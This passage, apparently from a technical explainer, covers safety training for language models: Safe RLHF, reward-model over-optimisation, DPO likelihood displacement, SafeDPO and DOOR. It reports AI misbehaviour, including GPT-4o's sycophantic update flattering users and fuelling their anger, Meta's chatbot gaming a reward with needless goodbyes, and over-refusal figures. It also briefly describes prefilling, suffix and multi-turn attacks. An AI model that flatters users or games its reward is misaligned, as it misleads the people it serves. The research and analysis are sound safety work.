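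After choosing a score, Meta converted it to log-odds and rescaled the results to a standard spread. This kept training stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. A recall of 0.55 means that 550 of every 1,000 unsafe replies scored below the threshold and 450 scored above it. A precision of 0.89 means that 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, so about 68 safe replies scored below it along with those 550.

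On an untagged prompt, an unsafe reply with a safety score above 0.15 receives its full helpfulness score, which can be very high for a detailed harmful answer. The tags are therefore important, because the safety score of a reply to a tagged prompt counts even when it is above 0.15. But a harmful request in innocent wording is easy to leave untagged, and then only the threshold protects against an unsafe reply.

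Meta could have caught more unsafe replies with a higher threshold, but it would also have flagged more safe ones. The precision of 0.89 is probably higher than the threshold would achieve in ordinary use, because the test set contained so many unsafe replies. About 44% of replies in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe, and if the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged around 5% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe replies at the same rate on ordinary prompts, where perhaps 1% of replies are unsafe, about nine in ten flagged replies would be safe. The false alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary prompts, since few replies to a cake recipe request come near the threshold, but borderline prompts may well be an exception.

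### Setting a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, the method that Dai and colleagues proposed, has the developer set a limit on harm and lets training find the weight:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E[R] is the policy's average reward for helpfulness (less the KL penalty), and E[C] is its average cost. The developer sets d, and a higher d demands a lower average cost. To enforce the limit, training uses a multiplier, λ, which can't go below zero:

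E[R] − λ × (E[C] + d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase this expression and λ to decrease it. For any fixed λ, the policy's update is the same as training on a weighted sum with ν equal to λ, but here λ changes during training. Suppose d is 0, λ is 1 and the average cost is 2, which is over the limit. In the simplest version, with a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 × 2 to 1.2, so harm counts for more in the next step. If the average cost later falls to −1, λ falls by 0.1, and usefulness counts for relatively more. A developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, but does have to choose d.

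Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, training new reward and cost models each time. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful, which it would not have been if it had simply refused everything. In human judges' comparisons, it scored 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Elo is a rating system from chess, and these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

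The improvement can't all come from the constraint, because from the second round onwards the researchers also added prompts from their own attacks on the model. They also compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF on the first round's replies, using one overall preference per pair for ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The two methods differed in their labels as well as their training. Annotators agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged them separately, so some of Safe RLHF's advantage may come from cleaner data.

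### The trouble with an average

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They switched to limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible reply stays within a limit.

Limiting only the average harm score lets very safe replies make up for dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They give the example of a model with two replies whose harm scores are −10 and 5, where any score above zero is unsafe. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but half of the replies are unsafe. In practice, a policy could meet the limit by refusing harmless questions very firmly while still occasionally giving instructions for making a bomb.

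They also showed this in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint made the model no safer, because it already satisfied the constraint.

Peng and colleagues address this by counting every cost below zero as zero. The two replies then average 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the penalty still applies. Training the same starting model with this version reduced the number of unsafe replies. It should also help with borderline prompts. In the table of weighted sums above, refusing the cleaners question scored well at a weight of 3 because its cost was −3, compared with −1 for the warning. If both costs count as zero, the warning scores higher at any weight.

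A drawback of this remedy is that the usual update can raise λ but never lower it, because the average cost can no longer fall below zero. If the cost model wrongly gives the warning a cost above zero, the penalty on that warning will keep growing for as long as the policy writes it.

Training also estimates the average cost from only a sample of replies, so the true average may be over the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces this limit with one that the trained model must satisfy with high probability. This protects against an unlucky sample, but the limit still applies to the average, so a model can meet it and still give an occasional terrible reply.

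*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the policy's costs with the reference model's. If each model's replies are sorted from least to most harmful, the policy's reply at every position should ideally have a lower cost than the reference model's reply at the same position. The developer can also give some positions more weight, for example by counting only the worst few per cent.

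The experiment compared seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different weighting. The version that counted only the worst replies had the highest share of safe replies, at 97% compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its replies scored as more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, but its worst replies were less harmful, which was the intended trade-off. It was also less helpful. Two of the seven versions gave a smaller share of safe replies than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%.

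These percentages come from the same cost model that the researchers had trained against, so they may be too favourable. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, one of the better versions improved modestly on Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%, with the rest tied. Another weakness is that the constraint adds up only the positions at which the policy beats the reference model and ignores those at which it does worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero by the end of training, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

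All of these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so the policy can stay within any of them while causing a type of harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

### What happens when a policy chases a score

Over-optimisation gets worse as a policy's score rises. Anthropic measured this in 2022 by splitting its comparisons in half and training separate reward models on each half. It then trained policies against a reward model from one half and scored them with one from the other. Early in training the two scores agreed closely. Later the policies gained less on the reward model they hadn't trained against, so some of their apparent progress came from quirks of the one they had trained against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

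The test probably understates the problem, because the same annotators labelled both halves of the data. Both reward models will learn any bias those annotators share, such as a preference for broken web links, so their scores will rise together. Anthropic warned that the two models might share failures in this way.

A direct measurement would need people to judge replies throughout training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

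The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They tested reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are numbers that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the formula has the logarithm of d inside the brackets instead of d.

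Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

Part of the shortfall is statistical. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, picking high-scoring replies partly means picking lucky ones. When quality and noise vary equally, a reply that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. But Gao and colleagues point out that under this kind of noise the true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Since the gold score fell, there must be another cause as well. The policy probably reaches replies unlike any in the comparisons, and the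 reward model misjudges them badly.

More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

A more recent study worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with:

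√(the smaller of K and log M)

K is the KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times the annotation justifies a KL budget only about a quarter larger and increases the achievable improvement by about 12%.

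In their theory, too, only comparisons relevant to the prompt count. The experiments used general prompts, including code and mathematics, so the formula may not hold for safety data. If it does, a developer with a million comparisons, 500 of them about drug doses, could choose a KL budget that suits most prompts but is far too large for questions about drug doses.

### When users' approval becomes part of the reward

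An over-optimised model can seem like an improvement to its users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

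OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal to any weighted sum can weaken the influence of the existing ones, even if their weights stay the same, because the policy has a new way to get reward, in this case by pleasing users.

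OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update anyway. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

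OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused by themselves.

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, which it described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. It then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with identical weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and different weights for love:

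| Weight on love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The love model had looked reliable before it was used in training. Across ten earlier chatbots, none trained directly on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in users' actual reactions. But people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This hardly mattered while Meta used the love model only to compare chatbots. Once chatbots were trained to raise its score, the most heavily trained one began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in reply after reply.

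The safety score also fell in both versions that trained on love. Users rarely reward a refusal, so the love model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Removing such examples from the training data had little effect, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The same problem could affect ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, since a user who wanted the poison gas in reply D is unlikely to give B a thumbs-up.

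These results also suggest that training can make replies more convincing to the people judging them without making them more correct. Users gave one chatbot 28% more hearts, although Meta's other reward model, trained on annotators' choices, scored it as 16% less helpful. Meta also found that the love model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It could therefore score a cheerful wrong answer as highly as a cheerful correct one, and training would make the replies more cheerful without correcting the mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because a lower helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean more errors. But paid annotators' choices can lead to a similar bias, as when Anthropic's reward model scored a fluent but wrong account of US elections too highly.

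Meta suggests that a future version could reward love only when the helpfulness score is high. That would turn one of the weights into a constraint, much as Safe RLHF does for harm. A needless "bye" that made a reply less helpful would then get no reward, provided that the helpfulness model scored the reply lower for it.

### Fresh labels, several reward models and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to keep having annotators compare replies from the latest policy, so that the next reward model learns about whatever that policy has started doing. Anthropic tested this with two policies trained on equal numbers of comparisons. The first was trained only on comparisons of early models' replies. For the second, a third of the comparisons used replies from recently trained policies, and another third used replies that a reward model had selected. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second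 policy. However, the experiment covered only helpfulness, and Anthropic collected no comparisons about harm for the newest policies' replies.

New comparisons also become harder to learn from as the replies improve. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of annotators' choices on the oldest data and 67% on the newest. Retraining can also weaken skills the model already had. When Meta trained a version of Llama 2-Chat only on samples from the previous version, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta had to bring back the best samples from earlier rounds.

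New labels can't correct a bias in the people who provide them. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were about as fresh as labels can be, because they came from people using the product, but they probably still pushed GPT-4o towards flattery.

Another remedy is to score each reply with several reward models and use the lowest score, or to subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose three reward models give a stock paragraph of warnings scores of 6, 2 and 1, and give reply A scores of 4, 4 and 3. A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to produce the stock paragraph. Under the lowest-score rule, the stock paragraph gets 1 and reply A gets 3, so A ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such combinations reduced over-optimisation.

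This works when the models make different mistakes. Three models trained on the same annotators' choices will share those annotators' biases, as the two halves of Anthropic's data did, and may all overrate the stock paragraph. Taking the lowest score could also make the policy overcautious. If one of three safety models mistakes a correct warning about toxic gas for a recipe, the warning gets that model's low score even if the other two rate it highly.

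Finally, a developer can stop training before true quality starts to fall. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training Llama 2-Chat. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise the score at any given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

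To stop at the right time, a developer has to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could find it from the gold score, but a developer training a real chatbot has only the reward model's score, which keeps rising, and whatever human judgements it can pay for.

The best point to stop training may also differ for helpfulness and harmlessness. One of the early Anthropic policies that overreacted to sensitive questions scored near the top of the range on harmlessness but still had much room to improve on helpfulness. Anthropic concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the overreaction but also left the policy less useful. Anthropic instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which only partly solved the problem.

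## Training the model directly on safety pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and developers soon used it for large models, including Meta's Llama 3. But the policy learns only from the two replies in each pair. In safety training, this can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often, even when every chosen reply is a refusal.

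### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning, which is the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

best policy's probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward / β), which grows with the reward. Each result is then divided by Z, the sum of these scaled probabilities over every possible reply to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

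Suppose that only three replies to the cleaners question were possible, and that β is 0.1 (the numbers here and in the other worked examples are illustrations):

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | 0.20 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.47 |
| B, refusal | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| D, helps make the gas | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

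With a β of 1, the multipliers would be 1.22, 1.11 and 1, and the policy would hardly move.

A developer can't apply this formula directly, because Z requires a reward for every reply the model could possibly write. However, Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

reward = β × log(best policy's probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected replies. As *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) points out, Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies and cancels. In the table, β times the log-ratio is 0.086 for A and −0.014 for B. Both are 0.114 below the true rewards, so the gap between them is still the correct 0.1.

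What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the probabilities of two replies under two models:

u = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log sigmoid(u)

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The policy now serves as the reward model, and u is the difference between its implied rewards for the two replies.

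### What one training step does

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with strength β × (1 − sigmoid(u)). At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so u is 0 and the factor 1 − sigmoid(u) is 0.5 for every pair. As in reward-model training, the factor is larger for pairs the policy gets wrong and shrinks as u grows, to 0.18 when u is 1.5 and below 0.01 when u is 5.

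A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A training step pushes all of these up for the chosen reply and down for the rejected one, including those for words that have nothing to do with safety. If both replies begin "I can't help with", the pushes on those words cancel exactly because the preceding text is the same, so the pair trains the model only on the words after the replies diverge.

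### How the loss improves while the refusal becomes less likely

The loss depends on u alone, so it rewards a wider gap without regard to how the gap opened. Take a refusal with a log-probability of −20 and a harmful rejected reply at −30, with a β of 0.1. (A log-probability of −20 is about one in 500 million, which is normal for one exact wording of a long reply.)

| | Refusal (chosen) | Harmful reply (rejected) | u | Loss |
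|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Refusal rises | −5 | −30 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Both fall | −25 | −50 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the log-probability of the refusal has fallen by 5 and that of the harmful reply by 20. The gap has widened by 15, so u is 1.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, as in the row above, but the refusal is now about 150 times less likely than before training.

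Probabilities must add up to 1, so other replies, which nobody labelled, have become more likely. These may be harmless rewordings of the refusal, or they may be instructions for what the user asked to do. The two exact wordings in the pair had very little probability to lose, but all replies depend on the same model parameters, so a training step that makes one refusal less likely will probably make similar refusals less likely too.

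Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop "likelihood displacement". It is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected replies fell, on test data as well as on the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a very simple setting. They asked small models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained each model with DPO on one prompt and a pair of one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, although both answers in the pair expressed disagreement. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", so the reversal was temporary in this case. But a developer who stopped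 at step five would have had a model that agreed with statements it was supposed to reject.

This happens because of how a language model represents words. Its final layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a token becomes more probable as the model's internal state lines up with its vector. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, so the subtraction cancels much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and the tokens that line up best with it gain the most. For Gemma-2B, the part of this direction unrelated to "No" was about twenty times as large as the part along the "No" vector.

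### Training on refusals and getting fewer of them

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo a chatbot's safety training. They used two chatbots that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. They kept 15% of the prompts for testing.

Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. Otherwise, a general reward model picked the preferred reply. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass through the pairs, with no helpfulness data to offset the preference for refusals.

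| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. In one example, a user asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama wrote the email after training, although its two original replies were short, polite refusals, one of which the reward model had picked as better.

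For more than 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals, so most of the training compared "No" with "Never" at greater length. To test this explanation, Razin and colleagues measured how similar two replies are inside the model. A model computes an internal vector before it picks each token. If S is the sum of these vectors over a reply, their similarity score is:

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

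CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) uses a dot product, which combines two vectors into a single number that is large when they point the same way. A higher CHES score predicts a bigger fall in the chosen reply's probability during training. The researchers trained three models on five sets of 512 general preference pairs, each set with a different level of similarity. Ranking the sets by CHES score matched their ranking by size of fall perfectly. Earlier researchers had suggested measuring how much the wording of the two replies differed, but this didn't predict the fall.

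In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two harmful replies tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful replies, also lowered the refusal rate.

The researchers' fix was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, around 18 pairs. They also tried adding an imitation term, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen reply a higher probability, and replacing the data with human-labelled pairs of refusals and harmful replies from a variety of models.

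| Training | Chosen reply's log-probability, Gemma | Chosen reply's log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the imitation term |

The last row shows that a fall in the chosen replies' likelihood isn't dangerous in itself. After filtering, the chosen refusals' probability still fell by most of the earlier amount, but this time the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A developer who monitors only the chosen replies' log-probability could therefore abandon a good training run, so it is safer to measure how often the model refuses.

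Training on 5% of the data could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. The human-labelled data gives a less clean comparison because the researchers used one-fifth of the learning rate on it. They also chose the highest stable learning rate for each dataset, so the damage in ordinary training may be smaller. Filtering stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

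Changing the loss has had limited success. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that *Suan* (2026) describes as stopping the gap from growing without limit, also lowered refusals in the same experiment. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that its variant, SquaredPO, consistently reduced the fall in the chosen replies' likelihood, though the tests used ordinary summarisation and chat data. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead adjust how hard training pushes on each reply in a pair, because they found that models understand one better than the other.

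In the cleaners example, the risky pair is the one where B, the polite refusal, is preferred to C, the scolding one. An annotator would be right to prefer B, and a reward model could learn from that choice that scolding is bad. A model trained with DPO might learn the same thing, or the training might make both refusals less likely and D more likely.

### What an ordinary pair leaves out

The DPO loss doesn't account for whether either reply is safe. When both replies are unsafe, as in many of Meta's safety comparisons, training still teaches the model to favour the chosen one. If annotators ranked the replies by helpfulness, the chosen reply may be the only unsafe one. For example, they may have chosen a detailed burglary plan over a refusal because the plan does what the user asked.

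In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a developer ignores this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings in the Peking University data. Only 14.5% of its replies to the 200 dangerous prompts in XSTest were harmless.

Deleting every pair with an unsafe chosen reply raised the figure only to 26.5%. None of the remaining pairs directly rewards harm, but the deletion also removes every pair in which annotators found the harmful reply more useful than the safe one, and those are the pairs from which the model could have learned to refuse.

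For models that reason before they answer, a preference pair also may not show whether the harm is in the reasoning or the answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) points out that a safe final answer can follow unsafe reasoning, and DPO applies the same preference signal to both. Its proposed method scores the reasoning and the answer separately and learns from several candidate replies at once.

### Putting safety labels into the loss

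SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues developed at LG AI Research, needs a helpfulness preference and a safety label for each reply. Before training, it sorts the pairs with three rules:

- If the chosen reply is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen reply is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both replies are unsafe, discard the pair.

The rules follow from treating safety as absolute, with a reward of minus infinity for every unsafe reply. The exact solution then gives unsafe replies zero probability, any safe reply ranks above any unsafe one, and comparing two unsafe replies provides no useful information. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe replies at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which is reasonable because it can nearly always refuse.

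SafeDPO then trains on the sorted pairs with an extra margin, Δ:

loss = −log sigmoid(u − Δ × (h(rejected) − h(chosen)))

Here h is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. If both replies are safe, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If only the rejected reply is unsafe, the loss subtracts Δ from u. In the earlier example, where u was 1.5, a Δ of 5 raises the loss from 0.20 to 3.53 and the push from 0.18 to 0.97. The loss doesn't return to 0.20 until u reaches 6.5.

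Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy already puts an infinite gap between safe and unsafe replies. In their experiments, most of the safety gain came from sorting the pairs. A model trained on sorted pairs without a margin was nearly as safe as one trained with both, while adding a margin to ordinary DPO without sorting helped much less. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

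They compared the methods on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Method | Harmless replies to dangerous prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe chosen replies deleted | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO produced no harmful replies, while Safe RLHF produced 31. But SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, which include questions like how to kill someone in a video game, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to its absolute ban on harmful replies. A method that limits average harm can allow a small risk on a borderline prompt, whereas SafeDPO is designed to remove that risk.

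An absolute rule also depends heavily on correct labels. Suppose annotators find A, the warning about cleaners, more helpful than B, the refusal. If both are labelled safe, SafeDPO trains the model to prefer A. But if one overcautious annotator labels A unsafe because it mentions toxic gas, the rules swap the pair and the model learns to refuse the question. Because of the margin, it learns to refuse more firmly than it would have learned to answer.

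*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that SafeDPO's loss also follows from a softer rule, in which an unsafe reply loses a fixed amount of reward, C. The derivation yields a family of losses that includes SafeDPO's. Once the pairs have been sorted, the safety labels affect only the strength of a training step, not its direction. In SafeDPO this strength has a fixed maximum. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a version that keeps increasing the strength for safe replies that the policy ranks far below unsafe ones.

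On two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, their version scored higher than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless replies. But the results were sensitive to the settings. On the smaller model, a C of 30 worked best, and results got worse from 40 upwards. A slightly stronger push on safe-over-unsafe pairs helped, but a much stronger one made the model less helpful and less safe. The main scores also come from reward and cost models, so any errors in those models affect the scores.

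Bi-factorial preference optimisation instead merges the safety and helpfulness labels into one overall ranking of replies and trains on that in a single stage. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced C-DPO, a constrained version of DPO. The developer scores each reply as reward − λ × cost, the same weighted sum that reinforcement learning can use, and relabels the pairs by the result. If λ is too low, a detailed burglary plan can still become the chosen reply. Liu and colleagues report that C-DPO achieves higher rewards than a safe RLHF method under the same limit on harm. But as Nguyen and colleagues note, the developer has to train a reward model and a cost model to produce the scores, which gives up much of DPO's simplicity.

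SACPO runs DPO for helpfulness, then again for safety, starting from the resulting policy. It had the best balance in the XSTest table among the methods that allowed some harm. But Kim and colleagues tested a published SACPO model instead of training their own, so part of its lead over Safe RLHF could come from a different starting point.

All of these methods treat safety as one quantity. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that this can produce a model that looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Their method gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training. If a model already refuses weapons requests but still gives bad advice about self-harm, training would then put more pressure only on self-harm.

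### Training refusal and unlearning separately

None of the safety labels above removes the original weakness, because each loss still depends on a gap between two replies. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, replace the gap with two separate goals. One term makes the safe reply more likely, and the other makes the harmful reply less likely:

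loss = −log π(safe reply) − (2/β) × log sigmoid(−β × log(π(harmful reply) / π_ref(harmful reply)))

The first term is ordinary imitation of the refusal. If the refusal's log-probability falls from −20 to −25, this term grows by 5, however far the harmful reply's probability has fallen. Training therefore keeps pushing the refusal's probability up at full strength, whereas in DPO that push weakens once the gap between the two replies is wide. The second term is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing something it has learned. Its push weakens as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so that training doesn't damage the model by endlessly driving that reply's probability towards zero.

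The method, called DOOR, also puts the opening words of a harmful answer in front of some of the refusals, to train the model to stop partway through such an answer. A weighted version, W-DOOR, trains more strongly on the tokens that matter most to a refusal, such as "cannot". The weights come from comparing a DPO-trained model with the reference model, token by token. The rest of the training uses ordinary questions and answers to preserve the model's general abilities.

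Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each method and then attacked it. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A suffix attack adds a computed string of text to the request, and a multi-turn attack leads up to the request over several messages. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, and how many XSTest prompts each model refused:

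| Training | Prefilling | Suffix (GCG) | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Imitation of safe replies | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Training with DPO protected the model against prefilling less well than training it to imitate safe replies, even though DPO also used the harmful replies. DPO also led to the most refusals on XSTest, the researchers' measure of over-refusal. The fall in likelihood appeared in this study too, with the DPO model giving the safe reply a lower probability after a harmful opening than the original model had.

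DOOR did much better than DPO against prefilling but only slightly better than imitation alone, so most of its lead over DPO probably comes from the imitation term. Against suffix attacks it beat both by four or five percentage points, which suggests that the unlearning term helps too. No method helped Llama much against multi-turn attacks, and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, DPO let through fewer of them (44.6%) than DOOR (52.5%), although W-DOOR did better than both. W-DOOR's extra resistance came with more refusals on XSTest, possibly because some of the harmful openings in its training data were innocent words.

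### How DPO compares with training a reward model

In theory the two routes lead to the same policy, but the proof assumes more data than anyone has. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, assume that the data covers every possible reply when they prove that their losses recover the best safe policy, while a real dataset usually has two replies per prompt. A reward model has no more labels than that, but it can still score a new reply by its resemblance to the labelled ones. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the policy on the new kinds of replies it produces as it changes.

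This matters for the failure that Razin and colleagues found. If a policy trained with reinforcement learning began to write pyramid-scheme emails, an accurate reward model would give them low scores, and later training steps would make them rarer. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy's new replies are never scored. The KL penalty also gives less protection, because β affects training only through the labelled replies and doesn't directly restrain the others.

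Against this, DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, although it is still prone to over-optimisation.

The most useful controlled evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. They trained DPO, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same starting model on the same 27,000 or so pairs. On XSTest, DPO on the harmlessness rankings was close to Safe RLHF, with a difference of six harmful replies out of 200 and two refusals out of 250. Five human annotators also compared the methods on 100 questions, with two replies to each:

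| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
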